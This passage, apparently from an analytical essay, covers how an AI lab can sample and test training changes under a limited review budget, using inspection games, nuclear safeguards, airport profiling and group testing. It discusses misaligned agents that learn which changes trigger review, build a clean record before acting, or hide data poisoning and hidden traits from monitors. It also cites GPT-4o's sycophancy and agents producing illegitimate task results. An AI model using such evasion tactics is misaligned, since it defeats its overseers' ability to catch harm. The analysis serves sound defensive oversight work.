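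The red-teaming metric comes closest to measuring reviewer sensitivity, but it covers the whole system, including automated monitors, so a lab would still need seeds to learn what the human reviewers add. Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as low to moderate because it needs a realistic, isolated copy of the lab's infrastructure.

The retrospectives look most useful for ordinary faults, but only if the lab chooses at random which changes people review. Otherwise the reviewed changes may have more defects because they were riskier to begin with. Chan and colleagues expect retrospectives to take the most effort of the oversight metrics, and suggest that companies start with easier ones such as time allocation. None of the four counts false alarms, so a lab could improve its detection figures by having reviewers reject more changes overall.

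### Many quick reviews or fewer deep ones

Reviewers with a fixed number of hours can read more changes or read each one more carefully. If a review takes t hours and the lab has T hours a week for N changes, the chance of catching a particular bad change is

(T/t)/N × s(t),

where s(t) is the sensitivity of a review that long. The lab should therefore choose the length that gives the most sensitivity per hour. Suppose the invented lab's careful reviews take two hours, which gives it 500 hours a week. The sensitivities in the table are invented too.

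| Time per review | Changes read | Obvious faults: sensitivity, chance caught | Subtle faults: sensitivity, chance caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 500 | 60%, 6.0% | 5%, 0.5% |
| 2 hours | 250 | 80%, 4.0% | 30%, 1.5% |
| 4 hours | 125 | 90%, 2.3% | 70%, 1.8% |

In the same total time, many quick reviews catch more obvious faults than a few deep ones, because reviewers find most obvious faults in the first hour. Quick reviews usually miss subtle faults, which reviewers can find only if they have time to understand the change. Automated checks and AI reviewers will increasingly remove the obvious faults before a person sees them, which favours fewer, deeper reviews. The choice is easier for critical changes, because the lab reads all of them anyway and extra time can only raise the chance of catching a fault.

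Very short reviews can also make expert judgment look worse than it is. The researchers in *TASTE* spent about six minutes reading each proposal and four discussing it, and a commenter on its LessWrong version doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion in that time. A lab can test this with its own reviewers by giving some of them one hour to review a seeded change and others four hours.

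### When a second reader or an AI assistant is worth it

If each reader independently recognises 60% of bad changes, a second reader catches another 24%. Spending the same hours on an unread change would give a 60% chance of recognising a fault in it. A second reading is therefore worthwhile only if the change has at least 2.5 times the expected harm of the most harmful unread change, measured the same way. A reward function for a flagship model easily meets that test when the alternative is a formatting edit, but a second reader is a poor use of time for the random sample.

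A second reader adds less when both readers tend to miss the same faults. In the earlier example with easy and hard faults, one reader finds 50% and two find 59%. Two would find 75% if their misses were independent. Becker and colleagues report conflicting results from experiments on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect. The lab should choose a second reader with different expertise and have both record their verdicts before they talk. A discussion afterwards can correct misreadings, as it did in *TASTE*.

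An AI assistant costs little to run, so its value depends on how it affects the human reviewer. If it doubles reading speed, the lab can cover twice as many changes, and random sampling catches more faults as long as sensitivity falls by less than half. The assisted teams studied by Brodeur and colleagues found 44% as many major errors as the teams without AI, so they would have had to work 2.3 times as fast to find as many errors in the same time, but they weren't measurably faster. For critical changes, speed doesn't compensate for lower sensitivity, because the lab already reads all of them.

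The lab can test its own assistant by randomly assigning seeds to reviewers with and without it. About 40 seeds in each group would usually reveal a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 30%, but detecting a fall to 50% would take nearly 400 in each.

It is safer for the person to decide first and then see the AI's findings. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this order because people tend to anchor on a recommendation they have seen. It loses most of the time saving, but as a second reader the AI can only add findings. If the AI's false-alarm rate is low enough, the lab could also run it on every change and send whatever it flags to a person. At a 5% rate, it would wrongly flag about 245 of the week's 4,900 sound changes, and checking those would use almost all of the lab's 250 reviews.

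## When an adversary chooses where to hide a change

Accidental faults happen regardless of the inspection rules, so if a lab's records show that past faults clustered in certain kinds of change, future ones probably will too. An adversary, however, can study the rules and put a dangerous change where they are weakest. The lab's past samples, risk score and measured reviewer sensitivity then become much less reliable.

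Adversaries differ in what they know and what they risk. A misaligned model, one with unintended aims, might write hundreds of changes a week and see more of the lab's verdicts than any employee. An outsider who hijacks an agent may know little about the lab's rules but risks little by trying. An insider knows the rules and may have access to the log, but could be fired or prosecuted.

Dresher (1962) warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* that the inspected side may tamper with the whole collection before inspectors draw their sample, to make a violation harder to detect. If the sample is drawn at random from a closed lot, each of the invented lab's changes still has a 5% chance of review, however well the change's author knows the rules.

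### Keeping the draw unpredictable

That guarantee fails if anyone can predict or steer the draw. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. In theory the fines should have covered the full cost, because the fares, fines and frequency of checks were close to the levels Avenhaus recommends based on his model. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the checks were not truly random. Habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them.

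For the invented lab, an unpredictable draw has four conditions:

1. The random numbers don't exist until the lot has closed. A computer usually generates them from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who has the seed and the program can work out the sample. The lab can create the seed by rolling dice in front of witnesses, as many election auditors do.
2. No one person controls the seed. People from two teams can each supply half of it, without seeing the other half first.
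3. People can check the program that draws the sample. An AI agent might write it, so any edit to it belongs in the critical class. It should be short enough that an outsider with the log and the seed can recompute the sample.
4. Reviewers read everything the draw picks. If they replace long changes with short ones when time is tight, long changes no longer have a 5% chance of review.

The fourth condition has proved difficult in practice. Security games are models used to randomize the schedules of guards and patrols. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using one in 2007 to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US air marshals and Coast Guard later adopted others. Attacks are too rare to show whether these schedules prevent them, but fare evasion is common enough to measure. In a 2014 study, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues tested schedules on Los Angeles metro trains.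 Officers fell behind each time they stopped to deal with a fare evader, so a fixed schedule soon became useless. The researchers needed a plan that officers could resume from wherever an interruption left them. A serious finding will similarly interrupt the lab's reviewers, and the lab should then hold the lot until they have finished the sample.

### Inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector who can't check everything and someone who gains by breaking a rule undetected. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats it as an ordinary statistical test that has to be extended because the person being inspected can influence the data.

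In Dresher's game, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the adversary sees each inspection as it happens. For example, there might be three weeks and one inspection. The adversary gains 1 if a violation succeeds, loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 for obeying the rules throughout.

The inspector might pick one of the three weeks at random. The violator's best response is to wait until the third week. Two times in three, the inspection has already happened by then, and the violator can safely break the rules. Otherwise the violator obeys the rules and loses nothing, so the average gain is 0.67.

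A formula in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) gives a better plan, which is to inspect in the first week with probability 1/4, the second with 1/4 and the third with 1/2. Violating in the first week then gains 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 on average. Waiting until the third week also gains 0.5, because the inspection has already been used by then only half the time. The second week gives the same result, so the violator gains no advantage by choosing one week over another.

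The inspector would do better still if the violator couldn't see the inspections. Picking a week at random would then hold the violator's average gain to 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. The lab gets this advantage by closing each week's lot before the draw, because the adversary then has to commit to every change before anyone starts reviewing.

Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can gain by announcing the plan. The inspector publishes the probability of inspection and decides when to inspect with a device like a roulette wheel, so that others can verify the probability. Von Stengel extends the result to repeated violations with different rewards. The inspector uses the same probabilities as before, which make a violation no more profitable than obeying the rules. In the model, the other side obeys until the inspections run out, then violates at every opportunity. A lab with a monthly budget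 of 1,000 reviews therefore shouldn't use them all in the first three weeks.

### How nuclear inspectors plan for the worst case

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses similar reasoning to check that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can't measure every container, so they measure a random sample. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains how the agency calculates the chance of detecting a diversion of one "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for one nuclear weapon.

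The calculation combines the chance that inspectors select a container with the chance that their instruments show something is missing. A diverter can take a lot from a few containers, which inspectors are unlikely to select, or a little from many, which makes each loss harder to measure. The agency calculates the detection probability across the range of such plans and reports the lowest.

In one of their examples, 23 items each contain about 0.4 kg of plutonium. A diverter who needs 8 kg would have to take plutonium from at least 20 of them, and a random sample of three would almost certainly include one of those items. As with a stolen election, a small sample works well because the adversary has to tamper with many items to do harm.

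Calculating a separate guarantee for each group can also be misleading. Bevill and colleagues give a synthetic example of a uranium enrichment plant with three groups of cylinders. A diverter who took everything from one group would face at least a 13.2% chance of detection. Taking almost the entire contents of one enriched cylinder and the remaining fifth of the material from the depleted group would lower that chance to 11.2%. If a harm needs several training changes, a lab that quotes a detection probability for each class of change may likewise overstate its protection against an adversary who uses more than one class.

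Sampling also can't catch a change that isn't on the list. *Inspection games in arms control*, a 1996 survey by Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, counts the perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea among the main challenges for the field since 1985. Iraq had built much of its weapons programme at sites it never declared, so better sampling of declared material would not have found that work. For the same reason, the invented lab has to block any training input that isn't in its log.

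### Why equal harms call for equal chances

Suppose that any of the 5,000 changes would suit the adversary equally well, and that reviewers recognise every bad change they read. With 250 reviews, the average chance of review is 5%. A plan that gives some changes a higher chance must give others a lower one, and the adversary will hide the bad change in one of those. So no plan can guarantee more than a 5% chance of catching it, and a uniform random sample achieves 5%.

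The adversary can't force the chance any lower. If it places its change at random among the 5,000, any plan with 250 reviews includes it 5% of the time. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* describes a general version by William Ruckle, in which an inspector picks k of n days and the other side picks ℓ days on which to break the rules. Choosing uniformly at random is the only optimal strategy for both, and the inspector catches k × ℓ/n violations on average. For one bad change among the lab's 5,000, that is 250 × 1/5,000, or 0.05.

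The earlier risk-based plans do badly by this measure. Reviewing only the highest scores guarantees nothing, and the compromise plan, which assigns 200 reviews to high scores and 50 to the rest, guarantees only its random floor of 1.1%.

### When some changes could do more harm

Some changes would let an adversary do much more harm than others. Suppose that 100 of the week's changes could each do ten times as much harm as any of the other 4,900. Let a be the chance that a high-harm change is reviewed and b the chance that an ordinary one is, and count the harm from an ordinary change as 1. An adversary then does an average of 10 × (1 − a) harm by picking a high-harm change, or 1 − b by picking an ordinary one.

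If one of these is larger, the adversary will choose that group, and the lab can reduce the damage by moving reviews there. The best plan makes them equal:

10 × (1 − a) = 1 − b, where 100a + 4,900b = 250.

The solution is a ≈ 90% and b ≈ 3.3%, or about 90 reviews in the high-harm group and 160 in the rest. The table compares this plan with some simpler ones.

| Plan | Chance of review, high-harm changes | Chance of review, other changes | Average harm from the adversary's best choice |
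|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 5% | 9.5 |
| In proportion to harm | 42% | 4.2% | 5.8 |
| Best worst case | 90% | 3.3% | 0.967 |
| Every high-harm change, then a random sample | 100% | 3.1% | 0.969 |

Reviewing in proportion to harm leaves six times as much harm as the best plan. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion about defending sites with a limited budget. The defender should concentrate on the sites where spending achieves most if the threat is chance events, but should spread the budget to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an adversary. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing the money in proportion.

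The last two rows are almost identical, so the lab loses practically nothing by reviewing every high-harm change, which is simpler to run and easier to audit. This supports the earlier rule that people should read every change in the critical class.

The result depends on having few high-harm changes. If there were more than about 280, the calculation would assign all 250 reviews to them and none to the ordinary changes. Following it would be a mistake, because the calculation assumes that the lab has classified every change correctly. An adversary who got a dangerous change classified as ordinary would face no human review.

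### When reviewers miss bad changes

Reviewers recognise some kinds of problem more easily than others, and an adversary will prefer the kinds they miss. If all changes could do equal harm, the lab should make bad changes of every kind equally likely to be caught. To do this, it should set the chance of reviewing a change in inverse proportion to the chance that reviewers would recognise a problem of that kind when they inspect it.

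Suppose a lab has 4,000 changes in which reviewers recognise 80% of problems, and 1,000 harder ones in which they recognise only 20%. A uniform 5% sample has only a 1% chance of catching a bad change among the harder ones. If the lab instead reviews 12.5% of the harder changes and about 3.1% of the easier ones, it has a 2.5% chance of catching a bad change of either kind. This is the opposite of the advice for one-off accidents, which was to favour changes that reviewers can judge well.

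Missed problems also change how reviews should be divided when harms are unequal. With 60% sensitivity, reading all 100 high-harm changes once still leaves an average harm of 4 if the adversary picks one of them, which is more than it could do with any of the other 4,900. A second independent reader lowers the figure to 1.6. If the lab used all 250 reviews on these 100 changes, giving half of them two readers and half three, the figure would fall to about 1.1, still slightly more than the harm from an ordinary change that nobody reads. In this model, the best plan therefore leaves no reviews for the other changes. But the harm classes may be wrong, so it would be safer to give each high-harm change two readers and use the remaining 50 reviews on a random sample of the rest.

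These figures are probably optimistic. They assume that readers miss different problems, whereas an adversary would prefer one that all of them tend to miss. The 60% also comes from seeded faults, which somebody at the lab thought of. Sensitivity could be much lower for a change designed to look routine, and the lab has no reliable way to measure how much lower.

### Carnival Booth

The best-known argument that targeted inspection can backfire comes from airport security. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed a system called CAPS, which compared each passenger with a secret profile and flagged the most suspicious for extra screening. It also flagged a small share at random. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) pointed out in *Carnival Booth* that passengers could tell when the system had flagged them, so a group could learn from harmless trips which of its members the profile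 missed.

They imagine an airport that can give 8% of passengers extra screening. If it chooses them all at random, every attacker has an 8% chance of extra screening, whatever the attacker has learned. If it chooses 6% by profile and 2% at random, an attacker whom the profile reliably overlooks has only a 2% chance.

To compare the overall results, Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that extra screening catches 75% of attackers and ordinary screening catches 25%. Random selection then catches

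0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%.

The profile catches 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26% of attackers who have fully learned how to avoid it.

They also simulated groups of attackers that made between one and ten trips, because nobody can be certain of a profile after only a few. They ran 7,000 simulated attacks for each setting and tried several possible distributions of suspicion scores. The profile did better than random selection at first but worse once attackers had made about four trips without being flagged. By six trips the profile was useless, and a more accurate profile barely changed the result.

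The paper goes too far in concluding that any such profile is less secure than random screening. In its own simulation, the profile does better against attackers who have had little chance to test it. The simulation's catch rates are guesses, and the real distributions of scores were secret. The paper's figures also imply that CAPS flagged the luggage of nine of the 19 hijackers on September 11, 2001, a far larger share than random selection would have, yet the paper cites the 10 it missed as evidence that attackers could evade it easily. The flags didn't stop the nine because at that time they led only to luggage checks for explosives.

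The paper does establish the narrower but still important point that a lab can rely only on the random part of its plan if an adversary can learn how a profile treats it. It also makes a good case for improving the checks that everyone goes through. In its model, raising the success rate of ordinary screening from 25% to 40% increases the total caught under random selection from 29% to about 43%. The equivalent for an AI lab is better automated checking of all 5,000 changes.

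### Risk scores and earned trust

An AI agent has many more chances than an airline passenger to learn what triggers an inspection. It may submit hundreds of harmless changes a week, and it may see which ones a person read. The learning doesn't have to be deliberate if the lab's training rewards approved changes.

The lab can slow this down by hiding the risk scores from its agents, releasing all of a lot's verdicts together, and not training agents on which changes went to human review. These precautions are worthwhile, but the lab can't be sure they work, because an insider may already know how the score behaves and a model may guess much of it from general knowledge of software. When the lab states how well it is protected against an adversary, it should therefore quote the random floor, not the average chance of catching past faults. Under the compromise plan, the floor is 1.1%, even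 though reviewers read about 24% of harmful changes like those in the past.

Reducing inspection after a clean record has the same weakness. Dodge's continuous plan and Meta's runbook rules both do this, but an adversary can build a clean record by behaving well until the lab inspects less. The record then shows only that the adversary has not acted yet, or that nobody noticed.

A lab can still give lighter review to ordinary changes from an agent with a good record, as long as the chance of review never falls below the random floor and no record exempts a critical change from review. A change to a flagship model's reward function should get the same scrutiny whether the agent proposing it has a perfect one-year record or started yesterday.

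### When a small chance of detection deters

Sampling can protect a lab by catching a bad change or by discouraging someone from attempting one. Reviewing a random 5% of changes catches few bad ones, but it can discourage an adversary who has much more to lose than to gain.

In a simple case described by Avenhaus, violating is worthwhile on average if β × d is greater than (1 − β) × b, where d is the violator's gain from success, b is the penalty if the inspector detects the violation, and β is the chance of escaping. With a 95% chance of escape, the penalty must be more than 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the gain to deter a violation. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the bad changes they read, the chance of escape rises to 97%, and the penalty must be more than 32 times the gain.

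An employee tempted to cut a corner for a bonus may well face a penalty that large, but an outsider working through a hijacked agent may face none, since they lose only the attempt if it fails. The lab could retrain a misaligned model or take it out of use, but whether that would deter the model depends on its goal. If one success would achieve most of that goal, or if the model predicts that the lab will replace it soon anyway, a 5% risk of discovery is unlikely to deter it much.

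Repetition helps the lab. If an adversary submits one bad change a week, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them within 20 weeks is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

But on average, 19 will have gone through before the sample includes one. With 60% sensitivity, the chance of catching at least one in 20 weeks is 46%, and an average of about 32 get through before the first is caught.

How much this matters depends on how many changes the adversary needs to get past review. If a perfect reviewer inspects a 5% sample, a single change escapes 95% of the time, but 20 separate changes all escape only 36% of the time. The thief in von Stengel's paper needs repeated successes, because the largest reward comes only after stealing enough nuclear material for a bomb.

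The lab can also gain more from each catch. In von Stengel's model, catching a violator ends the game. After a confirmed catch, the lab can block further submissions from the source, then use its log to find and read everything that source has already proposed. Some of the 19 earlier changes may still be reversible, though not if they have shaped a model whose weights the lab has released. A cautious adversary also has more to lose if a full search is certain to follow a catch, and this policy requires no extra work until a catch happens.

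Deterrence depends on the adversary believing that inspections will continue, and Avenhaus shows how false alarms can undermine that belief. An inspector who is harmed by false alarms and expects everyone to comply would rather not check at all, which makes violating worthwhile. Full compliance returns only if the inspector credibly commits to checking every time and announces how strict the test will be. A lab that finds no dangerous changes for a year will be similarly tempted to move its reviewers elsewhere, so it should commit to a sampling fraction in advance and publish it. Publishing it doesn't weaken a random draw, because the 5% never depended on secrecy.

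### Does planning for the worst case waste reviews?

Most bad changes at the invented lab are probably honest mistakes, and reviewers catch fewer of them when they plan for an adversary. If nobody is trying to sabotage the lab, uniform sampling has no benefit and lets through about 25 more faults a week than reviewing the highest-scoring changes first.

Officials have made a similar objection to arms-control models, which assume that a country might cheat on a treaty it has just ratified. Avenhaus replies that the assumption is necessary even if the country is honest. To show that inspections make compliance the better choice, an analyst has to work out what the country would gain by cheating. That is a good reason to calculate the worst case, but it doesn't determine how many reviews a lab should devote to that case.

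In the invented lab, raising the chance of review for low-score changes by one percentage point takes 45 reviews away from the high-score group, so reviewers see about five fewer faults a week. At $20,000 per fault, that costs $100,000 a week. To be worth it, the extra percentage point must prevent at least that much harm from sabotage, so the expected harm from adversaries using low-score changes must be at least $10 million a week.

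This requires about one attempt a year if a successful attack costs $500 million, or one a century if it costs $50 billion. A lab that considers both figures possible won't settle the matter by calculation, but it can see that most of the disagreement is about how bad the worst harm would be and how often anyone would attempt an attack.

The mixed plan avoids the worst outcome under either view. It misses only about six more faults a week than reviewing the highest scores first, and it gives every change some chance of review. But for low-score changes that chance is guaranteed to be only 1.1%, which is far too low if one of them could cause a catastrophe. The lab should first set aside enough of the budget to review critical changes, then use the mixed plan for the rest. An adversary who avoids the critical class can then do less harm, and the minimum chance of random review mainly protects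 against changes the lab has misclassified.

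## Harm that reading one change cannot show

Some bad changes look fine even to a careful reader, so the plans so far, which rely on readers recognizing bad changes, can miss them. Several changes can each be harmless alone but cause harm together, and a dataset can look harmless row by row yet alter how a model behaves after training. Reading all 5,000 changes wouldn't reliably catch either problem, so the lab also has to review related changes together, test the trained model, and limit the damage from whatever it misses.

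### Changes that are harmful only together

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

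A reviewer who read only the thumbs-up reward would have had good reason to approve it. But the diagnosis was early, and the post reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so a single change may have caused most of the harm.

Random sampling does very badly on such combinations. Suppose two of the invented lab's weekly changes are harmful together, and a reviewer can see this only by reading both. The chance that a 5% sample contains both is

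(250/5,000) × (249/4,999) ≈ 0.25%.

If the lab produced one such pair every week, the sample would include both halves about once in eight years. The chance that it would include all three parts of a three-change combination is about one in 8,000. These figures overstate the chance of detection, because different people may read the two halves of a pair. If ten reviewers each take 25 changes at random, the chance that the same person reads both halves is about 0.024%.

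Even if people read all 5,000 of the week's changes, they could not consider each of the roughly 12.5 million pairs those changes form, so adding reviewers would not solve the problem.

### Reviewing by connection

Most pairs of changes are unrelated, so the lab can concentrate on the ones that might interact. It groups changes that involve the same component, dataset or goal, such as making one model more helpful. A reviewer then reads all the changes in a group together.

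Suppose the lab sorts the week's changes into 500 groups of ten and picks 25 groups at random. This still takes 250 reviews.

| What the lab hopes to read | 250 single changes | 25 groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| One particular change | 5% | 5% |
| Both halves of a pair in the same group | 0.25% | 5% |
| Both halves of a pair in different groups | 0.25% | 0.24% |
| At least one of ten bad changes, all in one group | 40% | 5% |

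Grouping makes the lab twenty times as likely to read both changes in a related pair, but only one-eighth as likely to notice one agent repeating a mistake across a group. The lab should therefore use some reviews for single changes picked at random. It could also read every group that contains a critical change.

The benefit of reviewing changes in groups depends on grouping the right ones. In the GPT-4o case, grouping by file might have separated the changes to feedback, memory and data, which were related mainly because they shaped the same model's behaviour. For rewards, a simple remedy is to have someone compare the full list of reward signals and weights with the previous run's list. They would see the combined effect of all the week's edits without having to guess which ones belong together.

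Groups should also include recent changes from earlier lots, since one change in a harmful pair may have been applied last month. An adversary could still split a harmful combination across groups.

### Data whose effect appears only after training

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly comic side effect that nobody foresaw. From late 2025, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI eventually found that one cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training data. To foresee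 the problem, a person reading the reward before training would have had to guess that it would favour answers mentioning goblins.

More worrying traits can spread through model-written data too. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a misaligned "teacher" model write data on unrelated subjects, then removed anything that hinted at misalignment. "Student" models, copies of the commercial model GPT-4.1, still picked up some of the trait when trained on the filtered data. Students trained on number sequences gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. Those trained on solutions to school mathematics problems did so about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

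The transfer worked only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. A lab that trains a model on its own earlier outputs may well meet this condition. The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The effect also appeared in later experiments that trained all of a small model's weights, though in most runs it disappeared as training continued.

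Other data is recognisably bad but makes up a tiny part of the whole. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, all small by the standards of leading labs. In each model, 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden behaviour, but 100 were not. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the model or the dataset. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. A lab picking documents at random would have to read about 1.2% of them, or 1.2 million in a dataset of 100 million, to have a 95% chance of opening even one of the 250.

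Automated screening can cover that volume, but it can miss harmful data too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed in a stress test that data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned. The monitor is one of several defences, and the test gave the attacking model many attempts to get past it.

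Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect of one dataset can depend on another. Some data had little or no effect when a model trained on it alone, but created a hidden behaviour after the researchers added clean data of a similar kind. In one experiment, this addition raised the share of test answers in which a small model showed a harmless planted habit from 0% to 72%, but only in the context linked to the habit. In another, misaligned answers in the relevant context rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. Adding unrelated data generally had a weaker effect or none.

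Clarke and colleagues tested a tiny image classifier and two small open models, with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, but did not test larger models or pretraining. The result still matters for review because neither dataset has to look harmful, and the clean one is harmless by itself. The same effect could also occur by accident if a lab trains a model on the outputs of several specialised models, one of which has an unwanted trait while the others supply the clean data.

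A reviewer therefore needs to check where a dataset came from as well as what it contains. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking the origins of both data and models. The invented lab's log already records who proposed each change, and it could also record which model wrote each dataset. If a model turned out to be misaligned, the lab could then find everything trained on its output. The lab could also forbid a model with known problems from writing training data for models that share its starting point, even if the data looks clean.

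### Dorfman's group testing

If the harm appears only after training, the lab has to train something and test it. Doing this separately for 5,000 changes would be very expensive. The American economist Robert Dorfman proposed a cheaper approach in 1943 for finding syphilis among army recruits. Aldridge and Ellis (2021), in *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe his method, which would work like this for training changes:

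1. Divide the changes into pools of equal size.
2. Train a small model with all the changes in one pool, and test how it behaves. Do the same for the other pools.
3. If a pool passes, clear all its changes.
4. If a pool fails, train and test a separate model for each change in it.

Suppose each change is bad with probability p and a pool contains s changes. Each change accounts for 1/s of a pooled test. It also needs its own test if the pool contains at least one bad change, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ˢ. The average number of tests per change is therefore

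1/s + 1 − (1 − p)ˢ.

When faults are rare, this average is close to 1/s + p × s. It is lowest when s = 1/√p, where it is about 2√p.

| Share of changes that are bad | Best pool size | Tests per 100 changes | Tests for the week's 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 6 | about 310 |
| 1% | 11 | 20 | about 980 |
| 2% | 8 | 27 | about 1,370 |
| 10% | 4 | 59 | about 2,970 |

When one change in a thousand is bad, pooling needs about six tests per 100 changes. When more than roughly 30% are bad, pooling doesn't reduce the number of tests. More elaborate schemes can need even fewer tests. *A strategy for finding people infected with SARS-CoV-2* (2020) describes one that uses groups of 350 and needs fewer than two tests per 100 people when one person in a thousand is infected.

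Putting related changes in the same pool reduces the number of tests further, because the bad changes then fall into fewer pools. *Network Group Testing* (2020) gives an example with 1,000 people, about 5% of them infected, in groups of ten. Dorfman's method takes 507 tests on average if infections fall at random, but only 151 if the infected people are in as few groups as possible. A lab that groups changes by connection for review can therefore use the same groups as testing pools.

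### When pooled tests fail

Dorfman's method assumes that a pool fails whenever it contains a bad item, and that an item is good if it passes when tested alone. Both assumptions can be false for training changes.

The test may not measure the right harm. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. A hidden behaviour is even harder to find, because the model may behave normally in every situation the testers think to try.

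Each extra stage also gives the lab another chance to miss the fault (*Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-time in Disease Identification?*, 2020). If each of two stages independently detects a bad change 80% of the time, and a change must be detected at both to be identified, the lab identifies only 64% of bad changes.

Pooling can also dilute the harm until the test no longer detects it. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* (2021) describes this problem in medicine, where a pool of mostly healthy samples can test negative despite containing an infected one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found something similar when it mixed good and bad training data. With 6,000 examples in total, misaligned behaviour appeared in tests only once the bad share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, though a signal inside the model appeared at 5%. One bad dataset in a pool of 32 equal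 ones makes up about 3% of the data, so it could easily pass a behavioural test that it would fail alone. A pooled result can also mislead the lab in the other direction, as in *Homeopathic Learning*, where the mixture was more harmful than its parts.

Tests can also miss two changes that are harmful only together. If both fall in the same pool, the pool fails but each change passes its individual test, and the lab must not clear them based on those individual results. If the pools are random, the two changes usually land in different pools, and both pools pass. A particular pair has only about a 0.6% chance of sharing a pool of 32. Grouping connected changes raises that chance, but the lab still needs to test a model trained on all of the week's changes together.

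Finally, a training run costs far more than a blood test. If a small run and its tests cost $2,000 (an invented figure), the 310 tests in the first row of the table would cost about $620,000 a week, roughly eight times as much as 250 reviews at $300 each. Pooled testing is therefore most useful for changes that people can't judge by reading, such as large datasets written by models.

### What software teams have learned

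Software teams already test changes in batches. If every change needs the same tests, a batch of 50 that passes saves 49 runs, as *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023) points out. When a batch fails, teams often use bisection to find the bad change. They test the software with only the first half of the changes, then keep halving the part that must contain the fault. Bisection takes at most 13 tests to find one bad change among 5,000.

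Evidence from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is especially relevant because it concerns slowdowns. Like a model's behaviour, speed depends on how the parts work together and is hard to predict from the code. At most about 1% of Mozilla's changes cause a slowdown. In *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection*, Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski (2026) used a risk score to test suspicious changes sooner and safer ones in groups. In simulations on past Firefox changes, this cut the number of test runs by 32.4% compared with a version of Mozilla's current practice. The average time to find the change that caused a slowdown stayed about the same, and the longest time fell by 26.2%. The risk score was only moderately accurate, and the final part of the data contained just 15 confirmed slowdowns, so the exact size of these improvements is uncertain.

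History can also speed up bisection. *BISCEPTER* (2026) studied three large systems and found that the newest 0.69% of changes introduced half of the bugs. Starting the search among changes more likely to have caused the bug reduced the number of steps by about 26% on average.

These savings will be harder to achieve in AI training. Each test in a bisection depends on the result of the previous one, so the tests have to run one at a time. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) reports that even in ordinary software, one step can take the software company SAP several hours for its HANA database. If each step needed a two-day training run, 13 steps would take almost four weeks. The result would also be less certain, since two runs with the same changes can produce models that behave slightly differently.

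Bisection has one advantage over testing changes individually. If two changes are harmful only together, it usually finds the one added second, because the harm starts there. Reviewers must then look for the other one among the earlier changes instead of blaming the second change alone.

### Can good results replace understanding?

If some harms can be found only by testing the trained model, a lab might decide that people no longer need to understand the changes. Agents would write the code, tests would show whether the results were acceptable, and further rounds would correct any mistakes.

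Repeated testing removes only the faults that the tests can detect, so faults that don't affect the scores, or that improve them, remain. Suppose an agent's evaluation code contains a bug that overstates how well a safety method works. The automated checks pass because the program runs without errors. Researchers usually investigate a disappointing result but have less reason to question a pleasing one, so the bug survives. In many fields, a later failure would expose the mistake without doing too much harm, but in safety research that failure might be the release of a dangerous model.

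Agents can also produce results that look better than they are. METR reviewed successful runs on its tasks of more than eight hours and found that at least 16% were illegitimate. Someone who understood the code might notice this without relying on the score.

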